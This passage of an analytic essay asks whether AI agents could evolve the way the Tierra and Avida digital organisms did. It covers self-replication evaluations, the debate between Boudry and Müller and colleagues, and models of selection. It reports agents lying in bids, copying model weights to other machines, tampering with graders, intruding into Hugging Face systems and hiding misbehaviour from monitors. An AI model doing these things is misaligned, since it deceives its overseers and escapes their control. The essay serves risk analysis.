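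The rules favoured lying in any case. The client had instructions to check whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, but it could not find out whether the promise was true. A winning bidder never had to do the work, and no client remembered an earlier lie. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their arena may not capture the long-term effects of reputation.

They nevertheless call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In game theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot spread once nearly everyone in a population uses that strategy. Testing this would require a population of deceivers, a few honest newcomers, and a rule that makes more copies of successful agents. The bidding arena had none of these, since nothing copied the winners' instructions and losing agents did not disappear. An agent had a reason to change because of the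 client's choice, and it worked out the change itself, using abilities and habits its model had acquired in training.

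## How AI agents are copied, changed and given compute in 2026

Outside experiments, the rules for copying agents and removing them come mostly from budgets, contracts and software that nobody designed with evolution in mind.

In August 2026, by its own count, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform, where they worked on research and engineering, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is about eight times the 3,600 programs in a typical Avida world, and eighty times the roughly 375 that filled Tierra's soup. But a large population does not necessarily meet the three conditions for natural selection.

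### What a new instance copies

An AI agent has several parts, and people can copy each part without the others. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds to text. The harness is ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. The prompt contains the agent's instructions, and the memory holds saved notes and the record of its work so far.

Starting another instance of an agent usually requires little copying, because the provider has already loaded the weights onto its servers and one copy can serve many agents at once. The new instance gets a prompt, access to some tools and a fresh record. A person can start one by typing a request, and a scheduled program can start thousands. Agents can also start helpers for parts of a task. This looks more like reproduction, especially when the agent writes the helper's prompt, but a helper usually does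 a different job from its parent and stops after reporting back.

Whether any of this allows selection depends on what later instances inherit. If a firm starts 1,000 agents from a standard template today and another 1,000 from the same template tomorrow, nothing the first batch did affects the second. If the firm instead saves its best agent's prompt and notes and starts tomorrow's batch from those, that agent's success has changed what gets copied. The simulated market for arithmetic worked roughly this way.

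Information can also spread among agents that never reproduce. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* summarises the company's account, in which roughly 10,000 agents worked in parallel, tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones, reaching the proposed solution in about 88 hours. The findings were more like replicators than the agents were, because a finding's merits affected how often other agents adopted it.

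### Agents that copy themselves

None of the above requires an agent to copy itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses "self-replication" more narrowly, to mean a model creating new copies of itself without being explicitly told to. AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests, divides the necessary abilities into four groups: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or compute, getting a copy to run on new machines, and keeping access to those machines.

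The best model in the first round passed 15 of the 20 families of tasks, and the hardest versions of nine. A pass required a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, a generous standard that a model succeeding 7 per cent of the time would meet. Models were good at using the websites of companies that rent out computers, but struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The accompanying paper, also titled *RepliBench*, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

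AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. They still did better at obtaining compute and money than at the later stages.

AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages, it would get through all four only 13 per cent of the time, even before allowing for detection. AISI adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being told.

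Those figures stop in summer 2025, and there is newer evidence that some models can carry out the whole copying process as well as its separate parts. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that models copied weights, harness and prompt to other machines in some attempts, and that a successful copy could repeat the process. The highest success rate came from a Claude model copying the weights of a different model, Qwen. Strictly speaking, that isn't self-replication, because the copy runs on Qwen's weights. It may also be less able than Claude to make the next copy.

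An agent could also spread without copying its weights, by copying only its harness and prompt and sending requests to a provider's model. Such a copy would resemble Tierra's parasite 0045aaa, which lacked most of the copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Unlike the parasite's host, which could not block this, a provider can charge for every request and close the account.

### Where new versions come from

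Developers change the weights by training a new model or by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Customers usually can't change a provider's weights, but they can rewrite prompts, add tools and edit an agent's memory. Changing a prompt takes minutes, while training a new model is slow and expensive.

A useful mutation in Avida has to spread from a single program over many generations, whereas a provider can move all its customers to a new model in a day. The new model doesn't have to outcompete running agents first, although the developer will normally have tested it against the old one.

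Models now do much of the work of producing their successors. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on its internal records. It said Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the work it measured. Full autonomy would mean finding a problem, then working out, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement.

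METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic removed a good deal from the published version of METR's review, and McCandlish accepted that this makes it harder for others to check.

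AI agents now cause some of the variation among AI agents, as sloppy parasites did among the programs in Tierra. But those parasites scrambled code blindly, whereas Claude's contributions are attempts at improvement, and people can reject them.

### Changes that a model proposes and a score keeps

Some systems automate the whole cycle of changing a program and choosing which version to keep. A language model proposes the changes, and software keeps the versions that score well, as in Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiments.

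*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes several systems of this type. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better programs and solutions to problems people give it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps successful changes for later generations. AIDE², from 2026, is a research agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and evaluates the results.

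Among present systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² come closest to digital organisms, because an agent's code affects how well it can write the next version. An AlphaEvolve program that schedules jobs or multiplies matrices has no such influence on its successors. Even in the two self-modifying systems, a version that would lead to excellent descendants can be lost if it scores badly itself, as some ancestors of Avida's EQU programs would have done. Keeping a varied archive reduces this risk.

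Proposing and testing variants takes compute, so how many to try is itself a question of allocation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models an agent that produces *n* variants of its behaviour in each generation and keeps the best. More variants always speed up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. For easy problems, in the most favourable case, the gain in speed grows roughly as

2 log *n*

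For easier problems, trying a hundred variants brings twice the gain of trying ten, but takes ten times as many tests. For hard problems, the gain is smaller and approaches a fixed limit as the agent tries more variants. When testing uses limited resources, the best number of variants is higher if the problem is easier or each test uses less of them.

All of this assumes the score measures the right thing. If it doesn't, trying more variants leads the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Ofria's test, for example, measured the wrong thing, and his programs stopped copying while they were being tested.

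### Who gets the compute

Firms buy compute from providers or rent their own machines, and AI developers divide up the compute they control. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* defines a program's fitness as the amount of compute that people choose to give its descendants. People might base that choice on an objective measure, such as how well the program does its assigned tasks, or on their own judgement after talking to it or testing the successors it designs.

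An agent's share of compute depends first on which project it works for. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, safety's share was 12 per cent. Soni notes that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Such a division reflects what the company wants done, and an agent assigned to a small project can't enlarge its budget by copying itself faster, as a program in Tierra could.

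Compute is still scarce, however. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a May 2026 estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When compute is scarce, somebody has to choose which agents run, but not necessarily by performance. A provider with too little capacity can raise its prices, limit each customer's use or make requests wait.

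Selection does act on versions of agents when customers move their spending to the ones that work better. The Price equation, which biologists use and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives, separates this effect from the effect of redesign. Write *z* for a trait such as the share of tasks an agent completes, *f* for fitness, here the compute its line receives in the next round, and a bar for the average:

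change in *z̄* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + weighted average of (*z*′ − *z*)

The first term is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is positive if agents that complete more tasks receive more compute. The second term measures how successors (*z*′) differ from their predecessors (*z*), weighted by the compute each line receives.

Suppose two versions have equal compute. One completes 60 per cent of its tasks and the other 80, so the average is 70. Customers then shift their spending until the better version has three quarters of the compute, which raises the average to 75. Both developers also release updates that raise each version's completion rate by 10 percentage points, which brings the average to 85. Selection accounts for 5 points of the 15-point rise, and redesign for the other 10.

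If everyone uses the same version with the same prompt, the first term is zero, so a company with 30,000 identical agents could improve them only through the second term. The number of versions in use, and how closely spending follows their results, would therefore be much better measures of selection than the number of agents running at once.

### Could agents pay for their own hosting?

An agent that controlled its own earnings could buy compute without waiting for anyone to assign it. Suppose it earns *e* dollars a day, costs *h* dollars a day to run, and needs *k* dollars to set up a copy. If it spends its whole surplus on copies, then

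days needed to pay for a copy = *k* / (*e* − *h*)

An agent that earns $12 a day, costs $10 a day to run and needs $20 to set up a copy can pay for one every ten days. A variant with the same costs that earns $14 a day can pay for one every five days. Its earnings are only 17 per cent higher, but it can copy itself twice as fast because its daily surplus is $4 instead of $2. Selection among such agents could therefore be strong where profit margins were thin. It would weaken as copies competed for the same customers and drove earnings down, much as Avida's limited rewards shrank when more programs used them.

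An agent that earns money would be a self-funding replicator only if its earnings covered its costs and paid for new copies, and if those copies inherited whatever made it profitable. If a company owns the account, the company decides what to do with the surplus, and may start more agents of the same kind or spend the money on something else.

In 2025, RepliBench tested some of the abilities this would take. Models handled cryptocurrency transactions well and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind required for ordinary financial services. AISI expected models to do substantially better with newer image generators, so the check may not have remained a barrier for long.

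These tests measured whether a model could carry out particular steps, mostly with simulated services. They show that models have several of the skills an agent would need to support itself, but not that an agent could earn more from real customers than it costs to run, month after month. For example, a model that can open an account and pay a bill may still have nothing to sell.

### How agents stop running

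Most instances end without a reaper, when they finish their task, reach a limit on time or spending, or are told to stop. The end of an instance is therefore poor evidence of failure, since an agent that does its job quickly may run for less time than one that gets stuck.

Customers and providers can end many agents at once. When a customer cancels a service, all the agents that depended on it stop, good and bad alike. When a provider retires a model, every agent that used it has to stop or switch to another. An agent that switches gets completely new weights but can keep its prompt, tools and memory. This kind of partial replacement doesn't happen in Tierra or Avida, where a program is a single sequence of instructions that survives or is removed as a whole.

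Developers may also halt their own systems for safety reasons. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training of its models after finding that they had hacked external systems belonging to the startup Hugging Face. Developers make such pauses based on the risk they see in a model, regardless of its value to customers.

Monitoring stops individual actions much more often. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action by agents on Anthropic's platform before it happens. In August 2026, the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Unlike an error in Tierra, a blocked action doesn't in itself bring the agent closer to removal.

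A provider can store the weights of a retired model and run it again years later. If the developer has published the weights, retirement may not be possible, because other people hold copies on their own machines. The model would disappear only if every holder deleted their copy. AISI points out that a developer also can't fix weaknesses in a published model once others host the weights.

The table compares these arrangements with the usual settings in Tierra and Avida.

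| | Tierra | Avida | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A program copies itself, or is copied when it borrows another program's code | A program copies itself using its own code | People and software start new instances; in tests, some models have copied weights, harness and prompt to other machines |
| Variation | Random changes to instructions, misfiring instructions and sloppy copying | Random changes, insertions and deletions | Developers train new models; people and models rewrite prompts, tools and code, sometimes keeping changes by a score |
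| Allocation of compute | The slicer gives turns according to program size, with a power that the experimenter sets | Merit, which depends on length and rewarded tasks, sets processor speed | Firms buy compute, and developers assign it to projects |
| Removal | The reaper kills programs when memory fills, mostly the old and the error-prone | A newborn program replaces a neighbour or its parent | Instances end with their task or budget; customers cancel services, and providers retire models |

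## The dispute over whether AI systems will evolve as these programs did

Firms and developers currently decide which AI agents run, and they hardly consider how well an agent copies itself. In Tierra, a program's success depended on little else. Researchers who know the Tierra and Avida results disagree about whether this difference will last and how much it protects against similar evolution in the meantime.

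### Competition between companies

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, started the current dispute with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition between AI companies already acts as natural selection on their systems, and that such selection tends to produce selfish ones. This can happen even if no company wants a selfish agent. If agents that gather more resources or are harder to switch off also get more work done, companies that use them will take customers from companies that don't.

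The simulated market for arithmetic supports part of this, since paying agents by results changed how the population behaved. But which behaviour spread depended on the prices, and neither version of the market favoured selfishness, since an agent had nothing to gain from it there.

Two philosophers, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They agreed that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies, but only if the AIs "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. A popular version of the article, also titled *The Selfish Machine*, explains that this condition matters because natural selection by default favours creatures that gain at others' expense, though it can also produce altruism, for example between relatives. A domesticated animal, by contrast, reproduces only if its breeder likes the result. Boudry,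 in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, adds that companies, regulators and consumers all press for AI systems that are obedient and helpful, even to the point of sycophancy.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they define evolvable AI as AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution".

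They apply the usual three conditions for natural selection to any information that gets copied. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains that success for an AI system could mean that people reuse, fine-tune or deploy one version because it performs better than another.

The three authors then distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria and control which systems reproduce. Their examples include Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve prompts by repeated variation and selection, and AutoML-Zero, which built short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra is their main example. They claim that selfish replication there reliably leads to cheating,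 parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

They cite Tierra for its sequence of parasites, resistant hosts, hyper-parasites, cooperators and cheats, none of which came from a coded goal. They cite Avida for adaptation, conflict and rising complexity, and its parasite experiments for the repeated evolution of harder functions. The experiments support some of these claims better than others.

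| Claim | Evidence for it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parasites arise without a designer | They appeared in run after run of Tierra | Any processor there could run any program's code; under Avida's usual rules no such parasites can arise |
| Cheats invade cooperators | A 27-instruction program in Tierra exploited the social programs | The social programs depended on jumps that a neighbour could intercept |
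| Conflict produces complexity | EQU evolved in 17 of 50 Avida populations with parasites and in none without | Researchers wrote the first parasite and its way into hosts |
| Deception evolves | Avida programs stopped copying themselves under test | The story is a recollection, and the test gave them the advantage |

"Reliably" is therefore too strong unless one adds that the system must leave something open to exploitation.

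### Why breeding might not stay safe

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider a breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but doubt that it is stable. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their main reason. Over thousands of years, farmers have bred livestock for traits that don't help the animals escape, and the animals have become easier to control. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive people or get around restrictions.

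They also argue that imperfect control favours the systems that escape it. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and attempts to eliminate self-copying AI systems could have the same effect. They conclude that humans must keep complete control of AI reproduction.

Such systems might also evolve much faster than living things. A language model could work out what it needs to survive, then find code that provides it, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated lineages. Tierra's sloppy parasites also moved code between programs, but blindly, so they give little idea of how fast a directed search would be.

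An organism can do great damage without being selfish in any ordinary sense. The three authors mention cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. Ramsey and Tao (2026) go further and argue that selfishness is the wrong worry about AI evolution. The token market is a small example of harm without selfishness. No agent there cheated or took anything from anyone, but most of their answers ended up wrong, which would have served a customer who needed correct answers badly.

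### Many breeders

Boudry answered the PNAS paper in the same journal with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses the argument of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He agrees with much of the paper. Like the paper, his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) criticizes debates about AI risk for concentrating on an arbitrary threshold of human-level intelligence. But he objects that today's systems are nowhere near an ecosystem scenario.

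He tests this on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify their own code. The PNAS paper presents it as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry points out that an agent there produces offspring largely because of its scores on two sets of programming problems, both chosen by people. By this standard, the 2003 Avida experiment was also partly breeding, since Lenski's team chose the nine operations. But Avida's programs copied themselves, and nobody decided which one would reproduce next.

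The PNAS paper had anticipated the comparison with domestication and objected that it assumes central control. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. The paper considers this more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication has usually lacked central control too. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made separate choices, often without thinking of them as breeding, and their varied preferences produced many kinds of dog. Varied selection might make it less likely that AI systems all develop in one direction, such as towards seeking power.

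This reply is good if the many breeders want different things, but weaker if they all face the same prices. Accuracy did not rise in any of the ten runs of the token market, because the same charge applied to every agent. A world with many customers who all want cheap answers and can't check them would resemble those runs more than it would resemble dog breeding.

Boudry's opponents also argue that later users can undo a company's efforts. A firm may select a model for docility, but a platform may then select its descendants for holding people's attention, and a criminal may select them for evading filters. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, but he compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. In his view, the harm comes from what people want, and calling the cigarettes selfish explains nothing. On this point the two sides mostly disagree about what to call the process.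 An attention-seeking agent would spread for the same reason under either description, although Boudry's makes it clearer whom to regulate.

Boudry uses chess computers to argue that cognitive ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. People have improved them for decades, and they now play far better than any human and are as easy to control as ever. But a chess program can only choose moves, so more skill gives it no new way to affect anyone's control over it. An agent that writes code and uses other people's computers has many more options, so we can't infer from the chess example whether it would be as easy to control.

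Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But exploitation can evolve without any drives and in far fewer generations. Tierra's parasites typically appeared after perhaps a dozen. One flipped bit was enough to produce them because the ancestor could already call a neighbour's copy procedure. A capable agent also starts with many abilities that selection wouldn't have to build.

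### Selection on outward behaviour

In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their claim that breeding itself can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, nobody will understand what goes on inside them, so people will have to judge them by their behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare, catastrophic failure. If a system fails this way once in 10,000 tasks, for example, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure.

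Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked like this. For most of history they knew nothing about genes or embryos and bred from the dogs they liked. He grants that AI development may be returning to that kind of engineering, and that this carries some risk.

Dog breeders saw their animals in the conditions that mattered to them. Ofria's programs in Avida stopped copying themselves only when they were being tested, which shows what can happen when a breeder's test differs from the place where the organisms reproduce. Avida's programs copy themselves, so this was not purely a case of breeding, but it still undermines any assumption that selection imposed by people produces what they intended.

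As real evidence of evolved deception, Boudry wants to see deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness that is heritable and useful in the environment where selection happens. Avida's programs also meet this standard if "deceptive" means only that their behaviour misled the experimenter, a sense Boudry allows for moths whose wing patterns fool predators.

Boudry denies that language models meet this condition. He argues that they produce deceptive text because they have learned from human writing and continue whatever story they are given. Fooling people doesn't affect whether a deployed model is reproduced, so in his view the model has no interest in doing it. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face pressure to survive.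 The experiments in which bidding agents made false claims fit this view, because the agents made most of those claims before their instructions were changed and never faced selection.

But the same question applies to a line of models instead of a single deployed copy. If evaluators reward a model for appearing safer or more capable than it is, they may give its successors more compute and keep the features that misled them. Boudry expects laboratories to notice deception and train against it, but they can only train against the deception they notice. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving and learned to hide it.

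### How close, and how bad

According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues cautioned in their April paper that no known agent could fully replicate itself, that self-improving systems mostly remained in sandboxes, and that people still kept AI systems running. By July they sounded more alarmed. They cited a 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues as evidence that AI systems had replicated themselves without explicit prompting, along with the newer experiments in which models broke into machines and copied weights onto them. Müller and colleagues acknowledged that these abilities had not come from evolution, but argued that they could start it.

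That reasonably describes one condition, but copies would also have to keep running, pay for or steal their compute, and pass on differences that affect how many further copies they make.

The authors also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm, as when the rejection of nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He accepts a narrower rule against irreversible catastrophes and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than the titles of their papers suggest.

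Boudry also thinks that some agents will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race similar to the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. He argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

The digital experiments only partly support his view. Tierra's ancestor and its parasite 0045aaa coexisted indefinitely, and Avida's parasites died out more often than their hosts did. But hyper-parasites in Tierra eliminated the parasites they preyed on, and early Stringmol parasites killed everything, including themselves. Distance protected the hosts in Tierra and in later versions of Stringmol, because parasites could reach only nearby programs. Software that can reach machines anywhere on the internet has no such limit, so biological parasites may be a misleading guide to how far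 it could spread.

Extinction also isn't the only bad outcome. A parasite that leaves its hosts alive can still take most of their resources, as Avida's did.

### Property rules and Tierra's parasites

Two years before Ray first ran Tierra, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler compared markets with natural ecosystems in *Comparative Ecology* (1988). An animal can get resources by taking them from another animal, often by eating it. In a market, property rules block theft and make trade voluntary, so a firm that wants resources normally has to offer their owner something in return. Both systems are competitive, but their rules determine whether competitors win by serving others or by taking from them.

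By this standard, Tierra's programs had a firm property right in their memory, but none in their code or processor time. Parasites used other programs' code freely, and hyper-parasites took the parasites' processor time. Avida's usual rules protect memory, code and processor time. Tierra's parasites are therefore better evidence about what happens when a resource is unprotected than about markets in general.

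Avida doesn't prove that markets are safe either, because its virtual computer enforces private memory every time. Real property rules depend on passwords, courts and people who notice that something is missing. A rough calculation suggests how good such enforcement needs to be. When the slicer gives equal turns, 0045aaa has about 1.76 offspring for each one of its host's. Suppose that some guard program removes each parasite with probability *q* before it reproduces. While hosts are easy to find, parasites still gain on them if

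1.76 × (1 − *q*) > 1

This is true for any *q* below about 0.43, so a guard that catches 40 per cent of parasites in each generation only slows their spread. If it catches half, a parasite has only 0.88 offspring for each of its host's, and parasites become rarer. But a mutant that the guard catches only a quarter of the time has 1.32 and becomes more common. The guard gives this mutant one and a half times as many offspring as other parasites, when it would otherwise have no advantage over them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear this effect from imperfect control.

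Human property rules already fail against some AI agents. Lo and Zhao describe an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Lo and Zhao describe no selection over generations, so this isn't evidence that agents evolve to steal. But it means one can't assume Avida's perfect protection when predicting how agents will compete for compute.

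### A model of AIs that design their successors

Mathematical models make it easier to see which conclusions follow from which assumptions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* assumes that humans keep control of compute and works out where evolution could still lead. In its model, a program's fitness is the amount of compute that people give its successors.

In this model, a program's own fitness matters less in the long run than its descendants' ability to design good successors. Start with one unit of program *n* and write *Z*(*s*) for the total amount of its descendants after *s* generations. The program's lineage exponent is the average factor by which that total grows in each generation, over a very long time:

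*g* = limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows

For example, suppose program A doubles in its first generation, but its successors only maintain their numbers. Program B only maintains its numbers at first, but its successors grow by half in each generation. After two generations, A's line has 2 units and B's has 1.5. After ten, A's line still has 2 units, while B's has 38. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, so B's descendants eventually make up nearly the whole population. The benefit of the harmful mutation that came just before EQU in one Avida population was similarly delayed.

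Fitness doesn't have to rise over time in the model. An AI might design a worse successor, which designs a still worse one, and if there is no other line, fitness can fall towards zero. To rule this out, the paper adds two assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every AI must have at least some fixed chance, *η*, of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all just like it. The population's fitness then converges to the highest value any line can reach.

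A weaker result holds if we assume only that each AI has at least a chance *η* of producing a successor no less fit than itself. The population's long-run growth per generation is then at least *η* × *f**, where *f** is the highest reachable fitness, although average fitness may keep fluctuating. For example, if *η* is 0.9 and *f** is 2, growth is at least 1.8.

Files can be copied almost perfectly, so locked copies are technically easy to make. But a provider can stop running an old model however fit it was, so in practice the assumption is as much about human decisions as about software.

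High fitness also doesn't guarantee that the AIs are good for people. If usefulness to humans is correlated with fitness and can't fall below some limit, it converges to the level predicted from maximum fitness. Without such a limit, a catastrophe remains possible even when fitness reaches its maximum. This result expresses mathematically Müller and colleagues' worry about rare failures, because the worst case can be disastrous even when the average looks excellent.

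Deception enters the model as an addition to fitness:

fitness = genuine capability + gain from deceiving evaluators

When human judgment determines how much compute a program gets, evolution favours fooling the evaluators as well as improving the work. A program gets the same extra compute whether its work improves by a given amount or only appears to. The paper provisionally recommends allocating compute by objective criteria instead, such as performance on a well-defined computational task.

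Ofria's test was objective in that no human judged the programs, but programs still got past it. Objective criteria would remove the advantage of flattering an evaluator, but people would still have to check that the task represented the work they wanted done.

The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its AIs can't change how they design successors in response to other AIs or to people's behaviour. A program's fitness also doesn't depend on how common other programs are, so the model has no counterpart to Tierra's parasites, whose success depended on having hosts nearby. And because the model assumes that people control compute, we can't use it to estimate how likely they are to lose that control.

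### A model of AIs that depend on people

Lo and Zhao relax that assumption. In their model, an aligned AI instance spends some of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed one spends them all on copying itself. Each lineage has an inherited probability of behaving in the aligned way. One would expect self-directed lineages to win, because helping humans slows a lineage's reproduction in normal times, and the general benefits of a thriving human population go to every lineage, even those that contributed nothing.

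Shared failures can reverse this. Instances of one lineage may use the same weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all. If people then restore the instances that helped them, a lineage that gives people some help is more likely to survive than one that gives none.

In an invented example of how the insurance works, nothing goes wrong in four generations out of five, and each self-directed instance leaves two copies while each aligned one leaves one. In the fifth generation everything fails, and people restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones. A lineage of only self-directed instances grows fastest until the first failure wipes it out, while a lineage of only aligned instances stays the same size. If each instance has a 40 per cent chance of being aligned, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 in each normal generation and falls to 0.4 of its size in the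 bad one. Over five generations it grows by a factor of 1.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 2.6, and no other probability gives faster growth in the long run.

The insurance is worth less if self-directed instances also recover, because people restore them by mistake or because they can restore themselves.

| Share of self-directed instances that recover after a failure | Probability of helping that selection favours |
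|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 20% |
| One third or more | 0% |

The exact figures depend on the invented numbers, but Lo and Zhao's full model has thresholds of the same kind. If people make too many mistakes in deciding which AI lineages to restore, selection favours no alignment at all. The same happens if the lineages are too good at restoring themselves, even when people judge perfectly.

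Evolution can also weaken both conditions. A lineage may devote resources to its own ability to recover, or the AI population may grow until people can restore only a small fraction of it. People must also work to tell aligned systems from self-directed ones. If everyone shares the benefits equally, those who leave this work to others do better, so the careful evaluation that alignment depends on can disappear.

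Selection for some alignment doesn't guarantee enough to prevent human decline. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow, that self-directed activity harms it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. Selection can then favour AIs that still do some good while the human population declines. In the model, AI lineages that can't recover without people shrink along with the human population, which prevents them from eliminating it. A shortage of hosts limited parasites in Tierra in much the same way. If AI can grow independently of people, that protection disappears, and Boudry's observation about parasites and their hosts no longer applies.

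Penalties for self-directed behaviour can help, but when evaluation is imperfect, weak ones do not discourage it and very strong ones can make faking compliance or evading control more attractive than complying. If people achieve alignment by restricting deployment, it erodes after they lift the restrictions unless people keep favouring helpful systems.

The model is general because it doesn't require AI systems to reason about any of this, but its basic mechanism only changes how common each inherited tendency is. A developer can retrain an AI system and change how every new instance behaves at once. Lo and Zhao also assume the harm to humans instead of deriving it from what self-directed systems do. The model therefore shows how dependence on people could favour helpfulness and how that advantage might end, but not how likely either is.

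### Who decides which copies get compute

The sides differ most over who decides which copies get compute. Boudry thinks people do. To him, a programmer who picks a benchmark, a customer who renews a subscription and a criminal who keeps the most effective version of an agent are all breeders whose choices determine what spreads. Hendrycks thinks competition leaves companies little choice, because those that turn down more effective agents lose to those that use them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think present systems are closer to Boudry's description, but expect people's control to weaken as copying takes fewer resources and more people influence which variants survive.

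In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. They would assess whether an agent system can create new instances, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later ones, how those change, what selects among them, and what the agents can reach outside their own software. They also propose recording each agent's lineage and barring agents from acquiring cloud computers by themselves.

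The simulated market for arithmetic would have scored low on two of these properties, since its agents couldn't create instances or reach anything outside it, but selection still changed them. A better test of control might therefore be whether anyone checks what is spreading and can still refuse it compute.

Suppose a company's software automatically gives more compute to the agents that earn the most, and starts new agents from their prompts and notes. Boudry could call the company a breeder, because it owns the machines, wrote the rule and can switch everything off. But if no one examines the agents that the rule selects, they may come to earn money in ways the company never chose, and the company will go on paying for their copies.
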